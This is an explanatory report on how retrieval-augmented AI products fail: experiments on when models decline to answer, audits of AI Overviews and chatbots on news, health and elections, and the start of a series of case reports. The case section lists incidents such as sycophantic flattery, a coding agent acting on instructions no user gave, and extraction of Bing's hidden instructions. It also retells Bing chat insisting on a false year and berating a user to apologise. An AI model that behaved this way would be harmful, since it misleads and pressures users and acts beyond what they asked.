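| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
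| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude made the fewest errors when the passages were sufficient, but more than twice as many as GPT-4o when they were insufficient. A developer could not have predicted the second result from the first. On larger sets of ordinary test questions, the leading models often answered correctly even when the passages were insufficient, partly from memory and partly because some questions had only two possible answers. A system that declined to answer whenever the passages were insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

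Joren and colleagues also report that models declined to answer less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%. They suggest that having any documents at all may make a model overconfident. But some of this fall is desirable, because documents make many questions answerable.

A fairer test uses only questions the system cannot answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 300 of these, created from features that a wiki about the game *Minecraft* documented only after March 2025. The system could search only older pages. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the older pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions. Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure of eight when it had no documents, but declined to answer when it had the older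 pages.

This improvement was typical. The experiment covered 27 models, some both with and without an extended reasoning step, for 40 combinations in all. A single search significantly increased correct abstention in 38 of them. The passages probably helped by showing the model what was missing. However, allowing the model to request up to two more searches reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Many current products let the model search repeatedly.

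Some models made a subtler mistake. Given the older pages, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as an error even when it is right, because a thing's absence from old documents is not evidence that it doesn't exist now.

Training a model to decline can make it decline less often. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 multi-step questions, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know" where the passages were insufficient. The model declined 11.8% of test questions before this training and 2.2% afterwards, apparently because the other four-fifths of the examples had taught it to answer.

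The researchers had more success changing the wrapper. A second model judged whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question, and a simple formula combined this judgment with the first model's estimate of its own confidence. The system declined to answer if the result fell below a threshold, which a developer can adjust to suit the product. For some models and datasets, this made the answers that users received 2% to 10% more accurate.

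### One misleading passage

Checking whether passages are sufficient does not help when they support a false answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and misleading evidence by giving models the same question with four sets of five passages:

- *supportive*, with all five slots filled by passages containing the answer;
- *degraded*, with three such slots and two related passages that lacked the answer;
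- *missing*, with five related passages that lacked the answer;
- *misleading*, with four of those and one passage edited to support a wrong answer.

One passage, about who sang a particular song, was edited only to change the name Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The three models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When Setiawan told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions with missing evidence. When given one misleading passage, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average, and of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

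Setiawan tried five ways of making the models more cautious. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that a model could answer correctly from supportive passages under the second method but declined to answer under the method shown.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
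| Also abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (by definition) |
| Also reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compare with an answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Check the passages against that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last two methods ask the model the same question again without any passages. The fourth declines to answer if the two answers differ and the model was confident in its answer from memory. The fifth uses a separate program to look for a contradiction between the passages and the answer from memory. Both methods stop most of the planted errors but discard a great many correct answers, because the small models answered only 12% of the questions correctly without passages. The fifth method also fails when the model remembers the same wrong answer that the passage contains.

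Whether the model is at fault here is debatable. Setiawan instructed the models to answer only from the passages, and the edited passage was sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A person with the same instruction and no other source would probably have named Anne Archer too. The answer was grounded in the passage but false, and correcting it requires a better source or a second one. The experiment was also artificial because none of the other four passages contained the right answer to contradict the planted one. The models abstained far more often on questions that required combining two facts, possibly because the edit broke the link between the facts.

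### Irrelevant passages and strict instructions

A model can also decline to answer a question that it would otherwise answer correctly. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on questions about famous people and places. The model answered 83.7% correctly without any documents and 77.6% correctly with three passages retrieved in the normal way. When given three true passages about unrelated subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

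The prompt explains this result. Fasolino told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. In the test without documents, the model was told to use its own knowledge. It named Colin Kaepernick's team correctly from memory, but declined to answer when the search missed the relevant passage. It was following the instruction, so a developer who wanted an answer would need to change the prompt. The experiment used only 37 different questions, some more than once. It also tested only one small model, and others may not obey as completely.

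In the formula, a strict instruction pushes a₀ towards zero, which leaves an accuracy of about r × a₁. Adding retrieval can then make a system less accurate if the model's memory is good enough, as *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) points out and as happened in Fasolino's test.

A looser instruction lets the model answer from memory. Whether this helps depends on how accurate its memory is on the subject. Suppose a product's search finds no evidence for 200 of 1,000 questions. A model that perfectly obeys a strict instruction declines all 200. Assume that with a loose instruction it answers them all from memory. If the questions are about famous landmarks and its memory is right 84% of the time, users get 168 more correct answers and 32 false ones. If they are about a company's private records and its memory is right 5% of the time, users get 10 more correct answers and 190 false ones. The same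 instruction could therefore suit a general search engine but be dangerous in a hospital's records system.

Strict instructions also prevent the model from using its own knowledge to correct a false document. Fasolino altered one to three of the retrieved passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. Of the questions the model had previously answered correctly, it failed 36% when one passage was altered and 72% when all three were. Many of these failures were refusals. The model repeated the altered detail in only 11% to 24% of all runs with altered passages, depending on how many were altered. More than half of the answers that repeated it also said that the information was insufficient, so a refusal does not prove that the model noticed the error.

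Thakur and colleagues let models use both the passages and their memory, and asked them to say when neither was enough. When their prompt restricted models to the passages, the models declined many questions they could have answered.

### Too many passages

If a search often misses the right passage, a developer can simply give the model more results. This raises r but makes the model's input longer. Muthyam increased the number of passages from two to five, and the text given to the model contained the answer more often each time:

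| Passages retrieved | Answer present in the text | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 48.1% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 79.6% | 36.7% |

Muthyam suggests that the additional text distracted the model, but also mentions a simpler possibility, that the prompt was cut short. The model was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old one that could take in only 512 tokens in this set-up, and the software cut off anything beyond that. The question came after the passages, so a cut at the end of the prompt could have removed it. Distraction alone doesn't easily explain why, with pieces of 140 tokens, the system got 26% of answers exactly right from four passages but 45% from five.

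Stronger models can make use of much more text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between four and 200 passages from a collection of 609 articles. For comparison, it gave them every article they needed, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones. With ten passages, both models scored at least 22 points lower than in this comparison. When the search found all the necessary evidence for 90% of the questions, Claude matched its comparison score of 68%, and GPT-5 scored 78%, compared with 82%. The test had only 50 questions, but the result suggests that missing passages hurt these models more than surplus ones did.

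Extra passages do more harm when none of them contains the answer. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, models correctly declined to answer less often, on average, when given ten passages instead of five. More text about horses and armour gives a model more material to build an answer from, even if none of it mentions copper. A developer who tests only answerable questions will see the benefit of extra passages but miss this harm.

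### Evidence present but unused

Sometimes the right passage reaches the model and the answer is still wrong. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason inside the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations to estimate how much each token contributes to the answer. The result is a map of links from the question and the passages, through the model's layers, to the words of the answer.

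Guo and colleagues compared maps of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three sets of questions that require combining facts. In correct answers, the links tended to form longer chains and draw on more parts of the text, and more of the activity was in the model's middle layers. In incorrect answers, the chains were shorter and a few tokens dominated. The researchers conclude that in these cases the model had matched the surface of the question to a passage without working through the question.

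The researchers did not check that the retrieved passages contained the evidence, so some of the incorrect answers in this comparison may be due to a failed search. Harder questions might also produce different maps whether or not the model answers them correctly.

A second experiment dealt with both problems better. The researchers assembled 667 questions, each with both supporting and distracting passages, and changed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences another. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. With the same passages and parameters, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers.

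The gain is evidence that weak use of the question causes some of the errors, though more than a third of the answers were still wrong. The researchers did not try other changes to attention of the same size, which would have shown whether these particular ones mattered. Developers cannot detect this kind of failure from the search results alone, because the right passage is there, and the interface may even link to it. They can find the mistake only by comparing the passage with the answer.

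### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence on misleading passages, irrelevant passages and internal pathways comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than those in leading products. Among the 27 models that Thakur and colleagues tested, larger ones used good evidence better and answered more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.60 between parameter count and accuracy). But neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often models correctly declined to answer, and some recent models, including the Qwen3.5 family, often denied that the item in the question existed.

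Extended reasoning did not solve this either. The researchers could turn it on or off in thirteen of the models. Without documents, turning it on significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none, mostly because the models gave denials instead of admitting ignorance. When the researchers counted denials as abstentions rather than errors, the results for reasoning and release date changed, but those for retrieval held.

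Strong models from different developers can also err in opposite directions. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered from the documents, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a developer who changes a product's model may still need to rewrite the instruction about when to decline.

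Setiawan did not test whether the strongest models would abstain when a passage is misleading. He cites earlier work in which leading models of the time readily accepted coherent, convincing false passages, even when these contradicted what the models had learned. A model that has learned more facts has more chances to detect such a conflict. But when the question concerns yesterday's news or a company's private files, even the strongest model has no learned information to compare with the document.

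## Audits of products in use

The experiments above used systems that researchers had built or could adjust. Auditors of a commercial product usually can't see its system prompt, the passages it retrieved or its filters. They enter questions and compare the answers with the pages the product cites, a reference answer or an expert's judgment. The rates they report reflect the model and the wrapper together, and depend heavily on the questions. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for 13.7% of the trending searches they ran on Google, whereas Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got one for 96.4% of their long health questions.

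### Comparing AI Overviews with the pages they cite

Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 Overviews from 55,393 searches. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each Overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages the Overview cited. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims.

| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
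|---|---|---|
| A page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| The pages disagree with one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

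The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in them. Two people independently relabelled 100 of the model's verdicts, and their agreed labels matched 98 of them. About 42% of the Overviews had no unsupported claims, while in 2.7% the cited pages supported fewer than half the claims.

An unsupported claim may still be true. AXS, a ticket seller, may well sell tickets for Coachella, and the model could have learned this in training or read it on a page that the Overview didn't cite. Even when a page contradicts an Overview, the page may be wrong. Xu and colleagues compared the claims only with the cited pages, so their 11% measures how often a reader who checked those pages would find no support for a claim, not how often the claims are false.

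The method also accounts for some of the 11%. In the category that included weather forecasts, the pages supported only 48% of the claims. Google had probably taken temperatures and wind speeds from live data, and the pages had changed by the time the researchers' software collected them. The researchers also left out pages on social media and video sites, which are hard to collect automatically. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

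Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured accuracy and support separately in a test for the *New York Times*. It entered questions from SimpleQA, the test that Kalai and colleagues used, into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded Overviews to Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged whether each Overview answered the question correctly, and one of Oumi's own models judged whether the cited sources supported each claim. According to the newspaper's article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the share of correct Overviews rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct Overviews that their sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

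The 56% is easy to misread. Oumi judged an Overview correct if it answered the question correctly, but fully supported only if the sources backed every claim in it. An Overview that gave the right date and linked to a page proving it would count as correct but ungrounded if it added one unsupported detail about something else. Oumi's chief executive asked how anyone could check such answers, but in some cases a user could have checked the answer to their question by following the link.

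Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi answered the first objection by saying that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version of the test differ by no more than about three percentage points. The second objection is stronger, because SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions.

### The dispute over source quality

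Researchers also disagree about whether Overviews use better or worse sources than ordinary search results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, entered 11,372 searches in seven countries in 2024 and in 243 countries in 2025. They rated websites with Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts sites into broad credibility classes. Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites and significantly fewer high-credibility sites than ordinary results did.

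By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that the pages cited in Overviews scored higher on average than the links on the first page of ordinary results, at 0.732 compared with 0.611. They used a score called PC1, which combines several sets of expert and public ratings into a number from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

Aral and colleagues drew most of their searches from older research collections, including questions posted on Quora. Xu and colleagues used only searches that were trending at the time, and just over half were about sport. Established news organisations cover a match or an awards ceremony within hours, so good sources are probably easier to find for a trending search than for an old Quora question. Xu and colleagues also collected their data later, from a single US location.

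The different measures explain less than they might seem to. Xu and colleagues argue that broad classes hide differences between sites in the same class. But when they repeated their analysis with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, Overviews still came out ahead. (Another measure, based on links between sites, showed a small difference the other way that was not statistically significant.)

What counts as an ordinary result seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues included every link on the first page, an average of about 32 per search, and half of these led to social media, video or discussion sites. They then repeated the comparison with only the highest links:

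| Ordinary results included | Average score of Overview sources | Average score of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The scores for Overviews vary slightly because each row covers only the searches for which both the Overview and the ordinary links included rated pages. Someone who reads just the top three links gets slightly better sources than an Overview provides, while someone who scrolls to the bottom gets much worse ones. All these averages leave out unrated sites, which made up about 40% of the Overviews' sources and half of the ordinary links.

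Agnoli and colleagues compared Overviews with the first five ordinary results for health questions. A program scored the pages on six criteria, such as whether they named a qualified author and disclosed their funding. Ordinary results scored slightly better on four criteria and about the same on the other two. Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic hospitals and government health services. This finding agrees fairly well with Xu and colleagues' when both comparisons stop at the fifth link, although Agnoli and colleagues contrast the two.

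Products also differ in the quality of their sources. *SourceBench* (2026) gave the web sources behind GPT-5's answers an average quality score of 89.1, compared with 79.9 for Google Search and 79.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources had little to do with whether those sources supported its claims, so more credible sources would not necessarily make the claims better supported. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the two search engines and found that their Overviews often had similar text but cited few of the same sites.

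### News and public information

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported a test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries. Aral and colleagues report that the tools gave incorrect sources 60% of the time and that Grok's error rate was 94%.

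The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so the articles were easy to find with Google. Some of the publishers blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites, so a tool that respected the block might have been unable to open the article. It could still have reported that problem, but the tools were generally bad at declining to answer. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so the 60% is a poor guide to errors on other questions. The versions tested are also well out of date.

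*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, appeared in October 2025. Journalists at public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant issues in 45% of the answers, sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. An answer with a true statement but a misleading attribution would count towards the 45%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeats the 45% and 31% figures.

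A broad definition of failure had an even larger effect in a study by the company Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, so the 90% figure does not measure how often the chatbots got facts wrong.

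Most audits ask each question once. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact instead asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and published its first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff scored answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects, such as support for asylum seekers.

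The errors Full Fact found were mostly about time and place. Chatbots sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current. When rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several gave one country's rule as if it applied to all four. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies. In the example in its title, the answer was wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, so the result of a one-day audit would have depended on the day. Overviews vary in the same way, because Google may generate a new one each time, and two identical searches seconds apart can produce one right answer and one wrong one.

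### False claims spread by governments

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, has tested chatbots over several years. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's tests, the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero, as developers gave them live web search.

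Part of this increase came from the chatbots answering more questions. In 2024 they answered 69% of the questions, so the 18% amounts to about 26% of their answers. Answering every question at that error rate would have raised the overall figure from 18% to about 26%, roughly half of the rise to 35%. The rest could be due to poor pages found by the searches, or to harder questions, since NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims that are current at the time. The chatbots also corrected a larger share of the false claims, so users received more true answers as well as more false ones.

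A test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard had more favourable results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The team wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery (Russia had shelled it). In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. NPR's journalists compared the results with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

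The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports complete failures in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). A chatbot's answer failed completely if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results did if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically.

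Both standards are generous. Nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers fell between a clear debunking and a complete failure. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI presented the story as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Likewise, a page of search results passed if it had one sound link, even if most users would have clicked on another.

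The chatbots' lead over the search engines is also less certain than 300 results might suggest, because the results all concern the same 15 stories. One of the four search engines, Yandex, is Russian, which may have raised the search engines' failure rate on stories from Russia. NPR's article does not give separate figures for each engine.

The machine-written summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. NPR collected 62 of them. Google's Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the story most of the time. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk it, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google replied that many of the answers NPR had marked as failures offered useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. It is fair to test for propaganda with rare questions, but the results give little indication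 of how often an ordinary user meets a false answer.

The available documents affected the chatbots' results. In the answers where it failed, Claude more often cited sites aligned with the governments concerned. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Much of a product's success against propaganda may therefore depend on whether someone has already published a correction.

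The language of a question can change which documents a search finds. When NPR asked ChatGPT in English how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition against their president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek the same question in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated a false figure from the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The chatbots also differ in other ways, so language may not fully explain the difference in their answers.

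### Health and law

Agnoli and colleagues took 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and entered them into Google in September 2026. The median question was 31 words long, far longer than most searches. For each question, doctors had listed what a good answer should and should not include. Saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections might earn 7 points, and recommending a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one might lose 8. GPT-4.1 graded the Overviews against these lists. In a check on 3,000 examples, its grades matched doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' grades matched one another.

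The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, but these scores are not the percentages of answers that were true or complete. Missing content caused 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false statements caused the rest. The doctors had written their lists for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than Overviews.

More worryingly, of the 2,065 questions for which doctors had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, the Overview made such a claim in 22.2%. A general check for false statements missed many of these claims. It passed 93.4% of the Overviews to which it applied, but 28% of those that passed contained a claim the doctors had warned against. The Overviews did much better on emergencies, advising users to seek care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

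Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the statements in the Overviews. One Overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of its cited pages contained that advice. Using a classifier, the researchers found support for 47.1% of cited statements. Because the classifier was stricter than human readers, they estimated the true figure at 56.7%, with a range of 45% to 69%. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

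These results look very different from those of Xu and colleagues, who found support for 94.8% of claims in Overviews about health. They had only 74 such Overviews, from trending searches, most of which were just a few words long. The audits also set different standards for support:

| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | Text compared with each claim | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches on all subjects | All pages cited anywhere in the Overview | 89.0% |
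| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | The particular passages that the links point to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 56.7% |

If an Overview cites one page for a statement that only another of its sources supports, Xu and colleagues would count the statement as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The stricter rule better reflects what a reader finds after clicking the link beside a sentence. The three teams also used different AI judges, so the differences between the rows cannot be attributed to the questions alone.

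How well an Overview's sources supported it was almost unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness against the doctors' lists (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Overviews for the riskiest questions lacked citations more often (17.6%) than those for the least risky (6.4%).

Agnoli and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The web pages may be out of date or at odds with medical consensus. The model may rely mainly on what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. To distinguish between these, someone would have to ask Gemini the same questions without retrieval and compare the scores.

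An earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. The Stanford-based researchers judged the answers themselves and found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it, so these rates also mix false answers with unsupported ones. Both companies have since changed their products, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

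### Voting questions and developer access

In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the practical details of voting in the US midterm elections. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). Overall, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

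Such questions are difficult because the answers depend on the place, as they do for Full Fact's questions about the four countries of the United Kingdom. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, postal voting and polling places vary by state, county and precinct, and change with each election. A search can easily find an official page for the wrong county or the wrong year.

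Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. This kind of interface, often called an API, lets outside programmers send text to a model and build their own products around it. It generally leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, and may leave out its search tool and some of its filters, unless the programmer adds equivalents. Products can therefore differ even when they use the same model. For example, the names that stopped ChatGPT in 2024 caused no trouble through OpenAI's API.

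Anthropic's objection is sound in principle, but it may not explain the result. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through Claude's ordinary web page. If so, the missing safeguards were not the main cause of Claude's error rate. The model still might not be the cause, because the web version has its own wrapper, and the two versions could have failed for different reasons.

Companies and testers had much the same argument in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test, run through developer interfaces, in which election officials and other experts judged about half of several models' answers inaccurate. According to Fortune (2024), a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot. The testers replied in the Las Vegas Sun that chatbots and other services are built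 on these interfaces. Some public websites, including Poe, offered the same Meta model the testers had used.

Proof News then put six of the questions to the free consumer versions of four chatbots. Meta's objection had some merit. In Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*, its spokesman noted that Meta AI, its consumer product, had directed the testers to authoritative information. But Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not follow their developers' own election policies. A result from a developer interface may therefore make one company's product look worse than it is and be about right for another's, which can only be determined by testing both the interface and the product.

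A single brand can also cover several set-ups. When a French newspaper reported that Mistral's chatbot often repeated false claims about France, the company attributed the problem to differences between versions with and without web search, according to Euronews (2025). The set-up could change an audit's result, but an auditor who names only the chatbot leaves it out.

### Tracing an error to a layer

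Comparisons in which most things stay the same give the best clues about which layer is at fault. SimpleQA allows such a comparison between Gemini 3 with and without web search. Google found that Gemini 3 alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and Oumi found that about 9% of Overviews built on Gemini 3 failed to give the correct answer. If both figures are right, web search removed about two-thirds of the errors. This estimate is rough, because Overviews use a customised version of Gemini and different people scored the two tests.

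Aral and colleagues ran the same searches about Covid in 2024 and 2025. Overviews appeared for 1% of them in the first year and 66% in the second, a far greater increase than for searches in general. A better model might explain some of the difference, but such a large increase on one subject suggests that Google changed the wrapper to stop suppressing these Overviews.

Aral and colleagues link the change to an order on free speech that President Trump signed in January 2025, and write that the change happened "almost overnight". Their data cannot establish the cause or the speed, because they collected the first set of results in October and November 2024 and the next in late August 2025. Google could have made the change at any time in between.

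The cause of a single wrong answer is harder to trace. Google's Overview once said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to the organisation's website, which listed him. The model may have misread the page. The page listed 165 people, so the retrieval step may instead have passed on a passage that left him out. Oumi notes that outsiders cannot know exactly what text Google gives to Gemini, and that the model may receive sources the user never sees.

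A repair doesn't reveal the cause of a failure either. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. This protects anyone who types those words, but it would work whether the fault lay in the model, the search or the documents. Auditors would need a log of the passages retrieved, the full text sent to the model and the version of the model that answered to tell which was at fault. Von Däniken and colleagues had records of this kind for their test systems, so they could separate failed searches from wrong answers.

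## Case reports of alarming outputs

A case report begins with a failure that somebody noticed, such as a threatening reply that a user posted online, whereas an auditor chooses the questions first and then counts the failures. One genuine case is enough to show that a product can produce such an output, and a good investigation may show why. Case reports cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counts the uneventful conversations and people rarely share dull replies.

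The best clues to the cause are usually what changed just before the trouble started and what ended it. If a company edited the instructions while the model stayed the same, and undoing the edit ended the trouble, the fault was in the wrapper. If the trouble started with newly trained parameters, the model is the more likely cause. The table applies this test to nine cases, though some of the results are judgments because the evidence is not conclusive.

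| Case | Date | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chat argues with users and threatens them | February 2023 | Both, in unknown proportions |
| Gemini sends a student a hostile message | November 2024 | Unknown |
| ChatGPT flatters its users | April 2025 | Both, mostly the model |
| Grok brings up South Africa in unrelated replies | May 2025 | Wrapper |
| Grok praises Hitler | July 2025 | Wrapper |
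| Grok 4 gives its surname as "MechaHitler" | July 2025 | Both |
| Claude's answers get worse for some users | August–September 2025 | Wrapper |
| Claude Code becomes forgetful and worse at programming | March–April 2026 | Wrapper |
| Claude Code acts on instructions that no user gave | 2026 | Unknown |

### How Microsoft built Bing chat

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing. Microsoft said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Five weeks later the company confirmed that this was GPT-4, according to Engadget's *Microsoft confirms Bing runs on the new GPT-4 model*.

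Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes the software around the model. A component called the Bing Orchestrator generated a series of search queries from the user's message and the conversation so far. The model used the results to write an answer with citations, and the software added items such as weather forecasts and share prices. Users could move between the chat and the ordinary search results on a single page.

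Several users obtained nearly identical copies of what appeared to be the chatbot's instructions, which referred to it by a codename, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that one copy was genuine, according to *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which mirrors Wikipedia's article. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced another in *Bing* (2023). These instructions required the chatbot to search whenever results might help, and to add no facts of its own if the results fell short. Its replies had to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and each had to be followed by short suggestions for what the user might type next. The instructions also said that the model's own knowledge ended at some point in 2021.

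### The argument about the *Avatar* sequel

Willison also reproduced a conversation in which a user asked where *Avatar* was showing and explained that they meant the sequel, *The Way of Water*. Bing replied that the film had not come out yet and was due on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, Bing correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. It then agreed that 2022 could not be in the future if the year was 2023, but insisted that the year was 2022.

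When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. Its replies became hostile over the next few messages. Bing accused the user of wasting its time and of not being "a good user", and finally asked them to apologise, change the subject or start again "with a better attitude". Two of these options appeared as buttons, one of which read "I admit that I was wrong, and I apologize for my behavior".

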